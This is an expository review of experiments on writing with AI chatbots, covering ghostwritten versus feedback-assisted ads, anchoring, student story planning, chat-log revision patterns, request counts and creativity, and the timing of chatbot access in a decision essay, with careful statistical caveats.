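Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, asked experts and non-experts to write the text of an advertisement. Some worked alone. Others used a language model either as a ghostwriter, which wrote the ad for them, or as a sounding board, which gave feedback on an ad they had written. Ghostwriting is AI-primary writing. The sounding board is close to human-primary writing, except that the model comments and the person makes the changes.

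Chen and Chan measured quality by how many clicks the ads got on major social media platforms, which is a noisy measure. If one showing in a hundred leads to a click, 10,000 showings produce about 100 clicks, and chance alone will move that number by 10 or more about a third of the time.

Non-experts who used AI as a sounding board wrote better ads than non-experts without AI, and they closed the gap with the experts. Using AI as a ghostwriter gave no significant benefit, and experts who used it this way did worse than experts who wrote alone.

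That is very different from Gero and colleagues' result, where AI drafts got by far the best marks. One likely reason is that an ad has to stand out, and standing out hardly counted in their grading criteria. A well-written ad can still get no clicks if it resembles everything around it.

Chen and Chan also measured the ads' semantic divergence, which is lower when texts are closer in meaning. Non-experts who used the model as a sounding board wrote ads close in meaning to the experts' ads. *Harnessing Abundance* (Kalman and Wan, 2026), which discusses the experiment in more detail, adds that ghostwritten ads had the lowest divergence of all and that the people who used the model as a ghostwriter revised less. Low divergence was a good sign for the sounding-board group, because the non-experts were becoming more like experts, but a bad sign for the ghostwritten ads, which were apparently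 converging on the model's most predictable ideas.

Experts could lose more than non-experts even if both stayed equally close to the draft. Suppose a ghostwritten ad always ends up four fifths of the way from what the writer would have done alone to the model's draft. In this invented example, the draft would get 10 clicks per thousand showings, an expert's own ad 14 and a non-expert's own ad 9:

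expert with ghostwriter = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 14 = 10.8

non-expert with ghostwriter = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8

The expert loses 3.2 clicks and the non-expert gains 0.8.

### From a wheel of fortune to a first draft

Chen and Chan attribute the ghostwriter's poor results to anchoring, a term from research on how people estimate numbers. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. They then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

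Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed a way to measure the strength of an anchor in 1995:

anchoring index = difference between the two groups' median estimates / difference between the two anchors

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36. It would be 0 if the number on the wheel had no effect on the estimates and 1 if the estimates moved as far as the anchors did.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number and adjust it until the answer seems plausible, which leaves them too close to where they started. Strack and Mussweiler later proposed instead that considering a number brings to mind facts that fit it.

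A chatbot's draft could influence a writer through either mechanism. Suppose Ana has to advertise her street market. Alone, she would have written "The good bread is gone by ten." The chatbot offers "Fresh food and friendly faces! Visit your local market this Saturday." If she adjusts the draft until it seems acceptable, she might cut "friendly faces" and stop there, without mentioning the bread. If the draft influences her by bringing things to mind, she will be thinking about vegetables and smiling stallholders, and might write a similar ad even after deleting it.

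But a chatbot's draft, unlike the wheel of fortune, is at least some evidence of what a competent ad looks like, so a writer who stays close to it may be right to do so. The wheel has nothing to do with Africa, so any influence it has is a mistake.

### Anchoring, saved effort or a draft people like

If writers anchor on the draft, ghostwritten ads should be alike and writers should revise them little. The same would be true if, more simply, writers wanted to finish quickly or thought the draft was good. The experts' poor results don't show which explanation is right, because an expert could have thought the draft was good and been wrong about what people would click on.

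An experimenter could test the effort explanation by paying much more for ads that do well. Writers who were only saving effort should then move further from the draft, while anchored writers should mostly stay near it, as Tversky and Kahneman's participants stayed near the numbers they were given.

To test whether people simply like the draft, an experiment would have to vary when they see it. One group would see the AI's ad before writing, and another would see the same ad after finishing their own. Both could submit whatever they wanted. People who just think the AI's ad is better should use it in either case, so if many more use it when they see it first, liking can't be the whole explanation. But people who see it first also avoid more work by using it, so this test would need the high pay as well.

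Some related experiments suggest that people can avoid following an example when they have a reason to. *Sparking creativity* describes one by George and Wiley, who asked people to think of creative uses for objects. Seeing common uses made people's ideas less creative, but their creativity increased when they were told to avoid those uses.

Kalman and Wan describe experiments by Luan and colleagues in which people worked with a chatbot over several rounds. The participants increasingly asked it for lists of ideas without developing any of them, and the results didn't get more creative. When participants were told to exchange criticism with the chatbot and refine the ideas, creativity improved from round to round. Saving effort explains these results at least as well as anchoring does, although the task was to develop ideas rather than revise a complete draft.

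Experts may also have trouble with AI because they are attached to their own methods. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* reports a laboratory experiment in which graphic design students with AI took 57% longer to carry out a design than those without it, and their work was no more creative. Videos showed them revising and redoing more. A field experiment with professional designers and a newer model also found that AI made this stage less efficient. These designers struggled with the AI's output, while Chen and Chan's writers tended to leave it unchanged, so the two groups of experts may have had different problems with AI.

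### Stories planned by students or by ChatGPT

In the ad experiment, the ghostwriter supplied the idea and the wording together. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, come closer to separating them. They had 285 university students write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on a second day. They randomly assigned each student to one of three arrangements for the second story:

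- In Human Confirmation, ChatGPT proposed ideas and wrote the outline, the draft and the edits. Students could choose an idea, approve the results or ask ChatGPT to try again, but the instructions told them not to offer ideas of their own.
- In Human Creativity, students thought of the story and outlined it without AI, following a seven-part structure. ChatGPT then wrote and edited the story, and students could again only give it instructions and approve or reject the results.
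- In Copilot, students and ChatGPT could both contribute at every stage.

ChatGPT wrote the draft in both Human Confirmation and Human Creativity, so the difference between them comes from the plan, including whatever students learned by making one. Both are stricter than ordinary AI-primary writing because students weren't supposed to edit the draft themselves. Gero and colleagues' writers, who also started from their own outline, could edit freely.

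Two fellow participants and two paid student raters scored each story from 1 to 7 without knowing the arrangement. Hosanagar and Ahn compared how much each student's score changed between the two days:

difference = average change in Human Confirmation − average change in the other arrangement

Overall quality was 0.43 points lower than with Copilot (p = 0.007) and 0.27 points lower than with Human Creativity (p = 0.079). A 2024 version of the paper put the two gaps at 0.34 and 0.32 points. That version compared the second-day stories and adjusted for characteristics such as writing experience. The published analysis uses each student's first story as the baseline, which should account better for ability.

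The revised figures weaken the case that a human plan makes a better story when ChatGPT writes the draft. By a rough calculation from the p-value, the margin of error on the 0.27-point gap is about 0.3 points, so the benefit of a human plan could be anywhere from nothing to more than half a point. Stories became less interesting when ChatGPT did everything, falling from 4.96 to 4.72 (p = 0.046), with no similar drop in the other arrangements. But everyone wrote without AI first, so tiredness or boredom with the task could have contributed to the drop.

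The students who wrote best on their own did worse in Human Confirmation than in the arrangements that let them plan. Hosanagar and Ahn also measured verbal creativity by asking students to name ten nouns as different from one another as possible. Students scored between 65 and 95. ChatGPT 3.5 scored between 82 and 88 in all twenty attempts, better than most people but below the most creative students. As with the experts' ads, people who have better ideas than the model have more to lose by using its ideas.

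Weaker writers improved most between the two days in every arrangement, but the arrangements may not be the reason. A student whose first story was unusually bad for them would probably have done better the second time anyway.

Planning by hand didn't measurably slow students down, since the total time they reported didn't differ significantly between arrangements. They said they spent 36% less time on the second story than on the first, mostly because drafting was much quicker.

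### What a human plan preserved

Hosanagar and Ahn used two measures of how alike the stories were. For story similarity, they turned each story into an embedding and compared it with the average embedding of the other stories in the same group. For genre similarity, they had GPT-4o label each story with one or more of nine genres, such as fantasy and mystery, and compared the sets of labels.

| Arrangement | Plan | Draft | Story similarity | Genre similarity | Genres per story |
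|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Confirmation | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.779 | 0.592 | 4.07 |
| Copilot | both | both | 0.743 | 0.527 | 3.76 |
| Human Creativity | student | ChatGPT | 0.710 | 0.533 | 3.55 |
| Without AI | student | student | 0.647 | 0.532 | 3.45 |

The story similarities look high partly because they compare each story with an average, which has more in common with each story than another single story does. If all the embeddings have the same length, the typical similarity between two stories in a large group is roughly the square of the figure in the table. That gives about 0.61 for Human Confirmation, 0.50 for Human Creativity and 0.42 for stories without AI.

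When ChatGPT worked from a student's plan, the stories kept almost all of their variety of genres (0.533 versus 0.532). They still became more similar as measured by embeddings, but only about half as much as when ChatGPT did everything (a rise of 0.063 versus 0.132).

Stories that ChatGPT planned may have been more alike in genre partly because they had more genre labels, and two stories with more labels will share more of them by chance. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Copilot stories also had more labels than unassisted ones without being more alike. Young adult fiction, the most common genre without AI, became less common as ChatGPT did more of the creative work, while fantasy, mystery and science fiction became more common.

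Some of the similarity left over in Human Creativity surely comes from ChatGPT's wording, and one student complained that the result "just didn't have my voice". But ChatGPT also adds ideas when it expands an outline, as the AI probably did with Gero and colleagues' essays. If a student's plan is that a girl finds her grandfather's letters, ChatGPT still has to fill in what they say, and it may fill in similar things for many students. The embedding can't separate these added ideas from the style of the sentences.

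The comparisons with unassisted stories are also less reliable than those between the AI arrangements. Students wrote all the unassisted stories on the first day, so practice or a wish to try something different could have affected the gap. The difference between 0.779 and 0.710 doesn't have this problem, because Hosanagar and Ahn assigned those arrangements at random.

Students who only approved ChatGPT's work credited it with more of the story than other students did, but were less satisfied with its help. When they wrote about the experience afterwards, they also expressed less pride in the story and described feeling "super removed from the content". Their ratings of how flexible the process was fell from 5.10 to 4.31 out of 7. There was no comparable fall in the other groups, although the difference between the groups' changes wasn't statistically significant.

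### The AI's idea in a person's words

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested a different arrangement, in which the AI supplies the idea and the person writes the whole story. Of their 293 writers, some had no AI, some could ask it for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Stories by people with access to AI ideas were more alike than stories by people working alone.

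Stories can become more alike when people write them from an AI's ideas, and the same seems to happen when an AI writes the draft from people's plans. We can't tell from these experiments which effect is larger, because they used different tasks and models.

*The influence of generative artificial intelligence on creative cognition of design students* reports that McGuire, De Cremer and Van de Cruys (2024) found that people who wrote a poem with an AI were more confident in their own creativity than people who edited an AI's poem (4.62 compared with 3.74, p = 0.003). Experts also judged the jointly written poems more creative (14.70 compared with 12.53, p = 0.026).

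McGuire and colleagues suggest that working together gave people more confidence, which led to better poems. The reverse is also possible, since writing a good poem can make someone feel creative. And because the editors got both the idea and the wording from the AI, we can't tell from this result which one did the harm.

The ad experiment has the same limitation, but non-experts who used the model as a sounding board wrote better ads. Feedback on an ad contains ideas too, such as advice to mention a deadline or open with a question. So ideas from an AI aren't necessarily harmful, and they may even be most useful to someone who already has a draft to try them in.

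### Newer models, and rewriting after the person has gone first

The experiments on ads, stories and poems all used models from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated them with current ones. Several later studies test parts of the same question.

In the closest study, *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) asked 486 people to think of new uses for car sensors. Everyone started with their own idea. The researchers then randomly assigned people to refine it without AI, with an ordinary chatbot, or with a model that either asked questions, made suggestions or rewrote the idea. People with car industry expertise rated the results.

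Rewriting improved the ideas substantially but made them less diverse, and people felt less ownership of them. Questions and suggestions also improved the ideas, without reducing diversity or people's sense of ownership. A second experiment, in which 640 people developed product ideas, confirmed these findings.

This supports using a chatbot as a sounding board, but it complicates the question of who drafts first. The person wrote first in every group, yet those who got a rewrite still fared about as badly as people who start from an AI draft. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a similar result for essays. When models edited human drafts in response to expert feedback, the essays became less diverse and differed greatly from both the original drafts and the edits that people would have made. Li and colleagues found no significant loss of diversity in their human-primary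 texts, perhaps because their software prompted ChatGPT to polish the text without adding anything new. Writing first may protect a text only if the chatbot then changes little of it.

For ads, the newer evidence is mixed. In a student thesis, *The Impact of Collaboration with AI Technology on Human Performance* (Cao, 2025), 100 people wrote short Twitter ads. Independent raters found the human ads more appealing and relevant than AI ones, and people wrote better ads after reading AI examples. Because they were revising, some of the improvement may have come from having a second try.

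A research summary from NYU Stern, a business school, describes the opposite pattern for image ads. Ads made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks per showing than ads by human experts, while using AI to modify the experts' ads brought no significant improvement. The existing design limited what the AI could do, so a starting point can constrain an AI that revises it, as well as a person.

Chicago Booth describes research on a wine seller's marketing emails, in which text from language models was about as effective as text from the staff writers, whether the models worked alone or with people. When the researchers switched to prompting Claude, its emails brought in more gross profit than the writers' emails. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), which combines the results of many experiments, finds small but consistent creative gains for people working with AI. That average can easily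 include some ways of working with AI that help and others that do harm.

The harm to experts probably depends on how good the draft is. If the chatbot's ad in the earlier example got 15 clicks per thousand showings instead of 10, the expert who stayed close to it would get 14.8, slightly more than the 14 they would get writing alone. But a better model wouldn't necessarily make the ads less alike. If thousands of advertisers start from the same excellent draft, their ads may soon stop standing out.

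## Chat records: what changes when writers ask the chatbot to revise

Li and colleagues didn't report how often their AI-primary writers asked for new drafts, but other researchers' records of chatbot conversations suggest that most people ask for only a few changes. In one laboratory experiment where people chose how many requests to send, those who sent more got higher marks for creativity, up to about eight requests. When another researcher assigned the number, people who had to make nine or more requests did about as well as people who could make only one.

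### One round of feedback

Asking for revisions creates a feedback loop. The chatbot writes a draft, the person comments on it and the chatbot writes a new version, which the person can accept, comment on again or edit by hand. Suppose Ana starts with this draft from the chatbot:

*Closing busy streets on summer weekends gives families cleaner air. Cafés also gain customers. Cities should try it this year.*

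She replaces the first sentence with one of her own: "My street market is impossible to reach on foot when the cars are queuing." Then she pastes the text back into the chat and asks for the point about cafés to become a point about deliveries, which can come before ten. The chatbot returns this:

*Summer weekends should belong to people, not traffic. On market days, queuing cars make it hard to reach the stalls on foot, and deliveries can simply arrive before ten. A trial this year would show what cities stand to gain.*

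Ana wanted the chatbot to change one sentence, but it changed all three. The revised text includes two of her points instead of one, but it replaces the sentence she wrote and keeps none of that sentence's ten five-word sequences.

This can happen because an ordinary chatbot rewrites the whole text, using the old version only as a guide. It doesn't have to copy the sentences Ana was happy with, and the models that edited abstracts for Da Silva and colleagues often didn't. Some writing tools avoid the problem by letting the model change only a selected passage.

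A sentence Ana adds by hand after her last request to the chatbot will stay as she wrote it, but if she adds it earlier, the chatbot may change or delete it in the next revision.

The loop also makes retention harder to measure. The new version contains none of the first draft's five-word runs, so a researcher who compared only these two texts might conclude that Ana had rewritten everything, when the chatbot wrote every sentence. Comparing her final text with all of the chatbot's replies would avoid this mistake, but it would also count some of Ana's words as the chatbot's, because the replies repeat things she told it, such as "before ten".

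### How often people ask for changes

Many people may never ask the chatbot to revise. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as press releases and reports. About two thirds of those who used ChatGPT said they had submitted its first output without editing it. The study took place in ChatGPT's first months, and the participants were doing the tasks for a study rather than for an employer.

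*Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild* (Mysore, Das and colleagues, 2025) analyses about 250,000 writing sessions from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and 68,000 from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, all from 2023 and 2024. The researchers kept only sessions in which the user sent at least one follow-up message after the first reply. These sessions had two follow-ups on average, so the average for everyone who asks a chatbot to write something must be lower.

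GPT-4o sorted the follow-ups into types, and the researchers checked samples of the results by hand. The most common types, each appearing in roughly 18% to 30% of sessions, were rewording or expanding the request, asking a question about the reply, asking for more output, and asking for a change of style or content. Most sessions didn't combine several types. Not every follow-up asked the chatbot to revise a draft. Someone selling handmade shoes, for example, asked for an eye-catching email subject line and then for ten others.

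Ana's request about deliveries was most like the requests to add content. People mostly made these when the draft lacked something only they could know, such as their own experience in a cover letter or a personal story in a speech. In these cases, revising did bring the person's own material into the text. Mysore and colleagues suggest that chatbots could ask for such details before they write, which might also save a round of rewriting.

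The logs don't show what people did with the text afterwards. Only 1% to 5% of sessions contained explicit praise, complaints or thanks, so when a conversation stops after the third reply, the person may have been happy with the text, given up, or pasted it into a document and spent an hour rewriting it.

### What students marked in blue

Madsen Hardy, Fassihi and colleagues (2026) studied both chat logs and finished papers in *Generative AI Use in College Writing Classes*. They taught introductory writing classes at Boston University in which students got ChatGPT Plus, learned ways of using it, and could submit work that was up to half AI-generated. After the semester, 50 of the 89 students let them analyse a paper, and 34 shared chat logs.

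The main figure, 8.2%, is the share of words in the 50 student papers that were in blue, the colour students had to use for text that ChatGPT had composed word for word. It depends on students' honesty and on how they decided which text counted as ChatGPT's. They didn't have to use blue for ideas from ChatGPT or for their own sentences that it had helped them revise, so the figure leaves out most of what ChatGPT did to their own writing.

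That omission matters because revision was the most common thing students asked for.

| Purpose of the request | Share of 290 requests |
|---|---|
| Revising existing text | 24.5% |
| Explaining a text or concept | 23.8% |
| Writing new text | 18.6% |
| Planning | 13.1% |
| Finding sources | 10.7% |
| Feedback without rewriting | 10.0% |

If Ana had written a paragraph and ChatGPT had replaced half of its words, she could have left it all in black. Something similar may have happened with the students who spoke English as a foreign language. Revision made up 27% of their requests, compared with 13.1% of other students' requests, yet they marked less of their text in blue (5.2% compared with 9.8%). The comparison is rough because there were only 13 of these students and the two revision figures are hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 24.5%.

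About half of the students used no blue text at all. In the papers that had some, it made up 13.2% of the words, and little of it came as whole paragraphs. Students also tended to ask for new text late in a chat, after planning or reading. Most of them evidently did not start from an AI draft, even though the rules let them use one for half the paper. They had chosen a class that encouraged experiments with AI, and their teachers were the researchers, so other students might behave differently.

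### More requests and higher marks

In a laboratory in Venice, Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, compared people's texts with their chats and had the texts graded, neither of which was done in the college study. They asked 360 people, mostly economics students, to write about 150 words on what they would create if they could make something just by thinking of it. The researchers gave 212 of them, chosen at random, access to ChatGPT and let them ask it anything. Four people who didn't know about the experiment's conditions then rated each text's creativity on a ten-point scale.

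People with access to ChatGPT scored 0.30 points higher than people without it, after adjustment for factors such as text length. About 77% of those with access sent at least one request, and this group scored 0.41 points higher than people without access. Those who never used it scored about the same as people without access. The first main result is therefore that people gained from using ChatGPT rather than just having access to it.

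Although people chose whether to use it, random access allows a check on this result. If access makes no difference to people who ignore it, the whole 0.30-point gain must come from the 77% who used it, which gives

0.30 / 0.77 = 0.39 points per user.

That is almost the same as the observed 0.41, so differences between users and non-users probably don't explain the gain.

The second result concerns how many requests people sent, and here there is no such check. Atzori and colleagues fitted a curve in which *q* is the number of requests:

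change in score = 0.269*q* − 0.017*q*²

The curve peaks where *q* = 0.269 / (2 × 0.017), or about eight requests.

| Requests | Predicted change from sending none |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.25 |
| 3 | +0.65 |
| 5 | +0.92 |
| 8 | +1.06 |
| 12 | +0.78 |
| 16 | −0.05 |

People sent about three requests on average, so the part of the curve beyond eight requests is based on relatively few people. A curve of this shape also has to turn down somewhere, so the formula could produce a peak even if scores really rose and then levelled off.

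One possible cause of the rise is that people who send five requests may care more about the result than people who send one, and would perhaps have written a better text anyway. The researchers adjusted for scores on a test of verbal creativity but not for effort or interest. The fall could come from people who kept asking because they didn't like anything the chatbot had given them, in which case the disappointing text caused the requests rather than resulting from them.

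Atzori and colleagues argue that the curve doesn't fit simple copying, because people who improve their text over several exchanges are doing more than pasting in an answer. But a count of requests can't distinguish these people from someone who sends eight requests and pastes in the eighth reply.

### Whose words the overlap counts

For the third result, the researchers measured how much each final text overlapped with everything ChatGPT had written for that person. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to distinctive words than to common ones. They also used another model, Claude, to identify people who had asked ChatGPT for an idea at least once. It identified a little over two in five of those with access.

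Asking for an idea went with an overlap score 0.303 higher. An overlap score higher by 1 went with 0.848 more points for creativity. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, the part of the benefit that comes with using more of ChatGPT's language:

0.303 × 0.848 = 0.257 points

The total difference between people who asked for ideas and people who didn't was 0.444 points, of which 0.188 was the direct effect of asking. Atzori and colleagues call this effect negligible and conclude that ChatGPT helped mainly by developing and expressing ideas.

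The results support a weaker conclusion. The direct effect is over 40% of the total, and its margin of error is so wide that it could be larger than the indirect effect. The indirect effect isn't quite significant in this version of the analysis either, though it is significant in a simpler version and in one that measures idea requests on a sliding scale. The analysis also includes people who never used ChatGPT, who presumably have an overlap of zero, so part of the apparent benefit of using more AI language may just be the benefit of using ChatGPT at all.

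As Ana's exchange illustrated, the overlap score can overstate how much of the wording came from ChatGPT. If someone pastes in their own paragraph and ChatGPT returns it with three words changed, the final text will closely match ChatGPT's reply, although the person wrote nearly all of it. Without a correction like Jo and Raghavan's, higher overlap can mean that people took more from ChatGPT or that they gave it more of their own writing to polish.

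Overlap with ChatGPT's text also rose with the number of requests, though by less with each additional one. There is no sign of an early drop in overlap, such as one might expect if each round of changes made the text more personal.

The researchers also randomly varied how people were paid, which helps test whether people stay close to AI text just to save effort. Some earned more for a higher score, some earned money only if they had the best score in a group of four, and some entered a lottery in which the score didn't matter. Neither the number of requests nor the overlap differed significantly between these groups, which is some evidence against the effort-saving explanation. But the pay didn't change the creativity scores either, so it may have been too low to change anyone's behaviour.

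### When researchers set the limit

To find out what extra rounds of requests do, researchers have to control how many each person gets. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 24 students to write an essay with no chatbot, with at most three requests to one, or with unlimited requests. The essay was about whether students should choose subjects that interest them over ones likely to lead to jobs.

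| | No chatbot | Up to three requests | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average requests | – | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Minutes spent | 22.5 | 27.8 | 30.4 |
| Similarity to the chatbot's replies | – | 0.444 | 0.552 |
| Would submit the essay as their own work | – | 62.5% | 25% |
| Grade | 88.7% | 88.4% | 89.4% |

The large gap in ownership comes from small groups: five of eight students in one group and two of eight in the unlimited group. An exact test on those counts gives p = 0.31. The other six students in the unlimited group said they were unsure, not that they wouldn't submit the essay. The difference in similarity wasn't significant either (p = 0.21), and there is no baseline, because Christenson and colleagues didn't measure how similar the essays written without a chatbot were to AI text.

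Even with more students, the experiment couldn't have isolated the effect of the number of rounds, because the chatbot in the limited group also gave short replies and had instructions to offer only general guidance. Those students would have had less text to copy however many requests they made. Most students in both groups started the essay themselves, so this was mainly human-primary writing.

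The chatbot also had no memory of earlier messages, which some students discovered only when it misunderstood their follow-ups. If a student wrote "make the second paragraph shorter" without pasting the paragraph in, the chatbot would have had no text to shorten. Some of the extra requests in the unlimited group may have been repeated explanations.

Huang (2025), in *Unlocking creativity with Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to isolating the effect of the number of requests. In two experiments, with 139 business professionals and 319 working adults, Huang randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT no more than once, four to six times, or at least nine times. Participants had 15 minutes to help a student turn $10 into as much money as possible in three hours. They listed ideas and then wrote the student an email about the best one.

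The supplement to *Unlocking Creativity with Artificial Intelligence* gives the scores for creativity, which judges rated from 1 to 7:

| Requests to ChatGPT | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No more than one | 3.49 | 2.62 |
| Four to six | 4.02 | 3.09 |
| At least nine | 3.39 | 2.68 |

People who sent four to six requests got the best results in both experiments. In the first, they also agreed most that the idea belonged jointly to them and ChatGPT. Huang assigned the number of requests, so the middle group can't have done better just because keener people chose to send more.

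This result partly conflicts with the curve from Venice, by which nine requests should be slightly better than five and much better than one. In Huang's experiments, nine were no better than one. The quota itself could have done harm. People who choose to send nine requests probably have nine things to ask, while people with a quota may have to invent some. Sending nine requests in 15 minutes also leaves only 100 seconds for each, including the time to read the replies and write the email.

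Huang's participants were also looking for a business idea and could use their requests for anything, so a fifth request might have been for another idea rather than another version of the email. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned people to one, three or six redrafts of the same text and then measured how much of their own wording and of the first draft remained. Such an experiment would have to control the number of instructions as well as the number of rounds, since one long message can contain more instructions than five short ones.

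### Rewriting without a person in between

Researchers have tested repeated rewriting more thoroughly without a person involved. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models repeatedly rephrased 30 news documents, each time starting from the previous version. Although the models were told to keep the full meaning, the texts quickly moved away from the originals in both wording and meaning. They moved furthest when three different models took turns.

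*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a less alarming pattern for sentences and paragraphs. Similarity to the original dropped at the first paraphrase and then mostly held steady, rising and falling slightly on alternate rounds as if the models were switching between two versions. Text length may explain some of the difference between the two studies, since a longer document has more details to lose.

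If the second pattern is typical, someone who asks a chatbot to improve a whole letter may lose more of their own wording in that first rewrite than in all later ones combined. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) finds that when models revise personal narratives, they change the wording, register and texture of the story. The new version reads fluently, so readers often can't tell whether a phrase that sounds like personal experience came from the writer or the model.

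Ana's exchange differs from these chains because she gives the chatbot new information in each round and can object when something disappears. The chatbot also usually has access to the earlier versions in the conversation, while a model in a chain may receive only the latest one.

Following editing instructions is closer to what people ask chatbots to do. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long series of edits to documents from 52 fields, including computer code and music notation. After 20 interactions, the best models of early 2026 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The damage was worse in larger documents and in longer series of edits.

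If the losses built up at a steady rate, each interaction would preserve 0.75^(1/20) of the content, or about 98.6%. Two follow-ups, the average in the chat logs, would then damage about 3%. But the errors were rare and severe, so most rounds may do no harm and one may change a date or drop a condition, which is harder to tolerate in a letter than a few slightly worse words. A person who checks only the paragraph they asked the chatbot to change will miss an error anywhere else.

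## Starting without the chatbot: a timed decision essay and tasks at work

A writer who starts alone may lose sentences when a chatbot revises them, but keeps whatever they worked out before reading the chatbot's version. In one 2026 experiment, people with 30 minutes to argue for a decision tended to do better if they worked alone at first, while people with 10 minutes did better with a chatbot from the start. In another experiment that year, professionals who wrote a draft and then refined it with AI felt about as much ownership as people who used no AI. Professionals who copied the AI's text were less satisfied with the next text they wrote by themselves.

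### A decision about contaminated water

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to imagine they sat on a city council. A company had contaminated the city's water and was offering to deal with the damage if the city dropped its lawsuits and gave up future claims. Participants had to use seven documents to decide whether to accept the offer, and explain their reasons in an essay. The documents included a leaked estimate of the cleanup costs, a government brochure on the chemical, a pamphlet by campaigners against the offer, and an interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday, which had no bearing on the decision.

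Some people had 10 minutes and others had 30, and everyone worked until the time ran out. Zhi and colleagues randomly assigned people to have the chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and had access to all seven documents.

The experiment tests when people have access to a chatbot, not who writes the first draft, because nobody had to ask the chatbot for a draft. Only 4% to 15% of the people in each chatbot group pasted any of the chatbot's text into their essays. People more often asked it to summarise documents or check facts. The results still matter for who should start, because people with late access had to work without any help for the first two thirds of the time.

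An essay earned a point for each valid argument from the documents, each reference to a document and each comment on whether a source was trustworthy. It lost a point for each fabrication, writing error or repeated argument. An essay with four arguments, one reference and one spelling mistake would score 4. A language model scored the essays, and its scores agreed well with one researcher's for 100 participants. After writing, people summarised the main idea of each document from memory, for up to seven points.

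| | Chatbot early | Chatbot throughout | Chatbot late | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Recall score, 10 minutes | 1.96 | 1.85 | 1.94 | 2.11 |
| Recall score, 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |

The two groups that had the chatbot from the start (early or continuous access) wrote the best essays when given 10 minutes and the worst when given 30. The evidence for this reversal is strong (p < 0.001 for the interaction between access and time), but the evidence for differences between particular groups is weaker. With 10 minutes, these two groups did significantly better than people with late access, but not significantly better than people with no chatbot. With 30 minutes, no two groups' scores differed significantly.

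The comparison between early and late access when people had 30 minutes comes closest to testing order alone. Both groups had the same chatbot for 10 minutes and worked without it for 20. The late group scored 1.26 points higher. By a rough calculation from the standard errors, a gap that large would come up by chance about 3% of the time if order made no difference. That would be significant for a single comparison, but Zhi and colleagues compared many pairs of groups and used a stricter test.

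Late access to the chatbot was of little use to people in a hurry. They got it with just over three minutes left, and 38% of them said they used it little or not at all. On average, they added 0.68 arguments in that time.

### What people did with 20 more minutes

Having 30 minutes instead of 10 raised the average essay score by 3.91 points for people with late access and by 3.01 for people with no chatbot. People with continuous access gained only 1.22 points, and the gain of 0.71 for people with early access wasn't significant.

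Zhi and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's answers anchored people, who then stopped looking for other arguments. In support, they counted the arguments in each essay that hadn't appeared in the chatbot's replies to that person. With more time, people who worked alone first came up with about two more of these arguments, but those who had the chatbot from the start added hardly any.

This count is biased against people who used the chatbot a lot, because an argument they saw in its replies doesn't count as their own, even if they would have found it anyway. People with no chatbot couldn't lose any arguments this way. Among people with continuous access, those with 30 minutes saw an average of 6.73 valid arguments in the replies, compared with 3.52 for those with 10 minutes.

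A simpler explanation is that the chatbot replaced some of the reading. People with 30 minutes and continuous access to the chatbot opened an average of 2.42 documents while writing, compared with 3.63 for people without a chatbot. Suppose Ana asks for a summary of the brochure and learns that the chemical is toxic. She may never find out that, according to the same brochure, nobody knows the risks at low concentrations. She would then have less material for her argument, even without being stuck on the chatbot's view.

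The recall scores also fit this explanation. Among people given 30 minutes, those with continuous access remembered significantly less than those with no chatbot. Those with early access also remembered less, but the difference was not significant, and those with late access scored in between. The two explanations lead to different advice, because a chatbot that sent people back to the documents would fix the reading problem but might still anchor them.

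The scoring also favours people who read widely. Listing six arguments scores higher than carefully weighing three against each other, and the score doesn't measure whether the decision was good. So the results show that working alone first helped people find and use more of the evidence, which is only part of what most people mean by thinking well.

Participants apparently didn't notice any of this. Their ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the chatbot groups.

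### Using the chatbot to find the other side

With 30 minutes, late access didn't raise essay scores compared with having no chatbot, but it made the essays less one-sided. Zhi and colleagues measured one-sidedness as the difference between the number of arguments for and against the offer. It averaged 4.41 without a chatbot and was significantly lower with late access, at 3.42, although both groups made about the same number of arguments.

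Those averages are easier to understand as a count of arguments for the side that got fewer. If every argument was either for or against the offer, that number is

(total arguments − difference between the sides) / 2.

People working without a chatbot made an average of (5.12 − 4.41) / 2, or about 0.4, arguments for the other side per essay. People with late access made (5.25 − 3.42) / 2, or about 0.9. The average was about 0.5 for people with continuous access and about 0.4 for people with early access.

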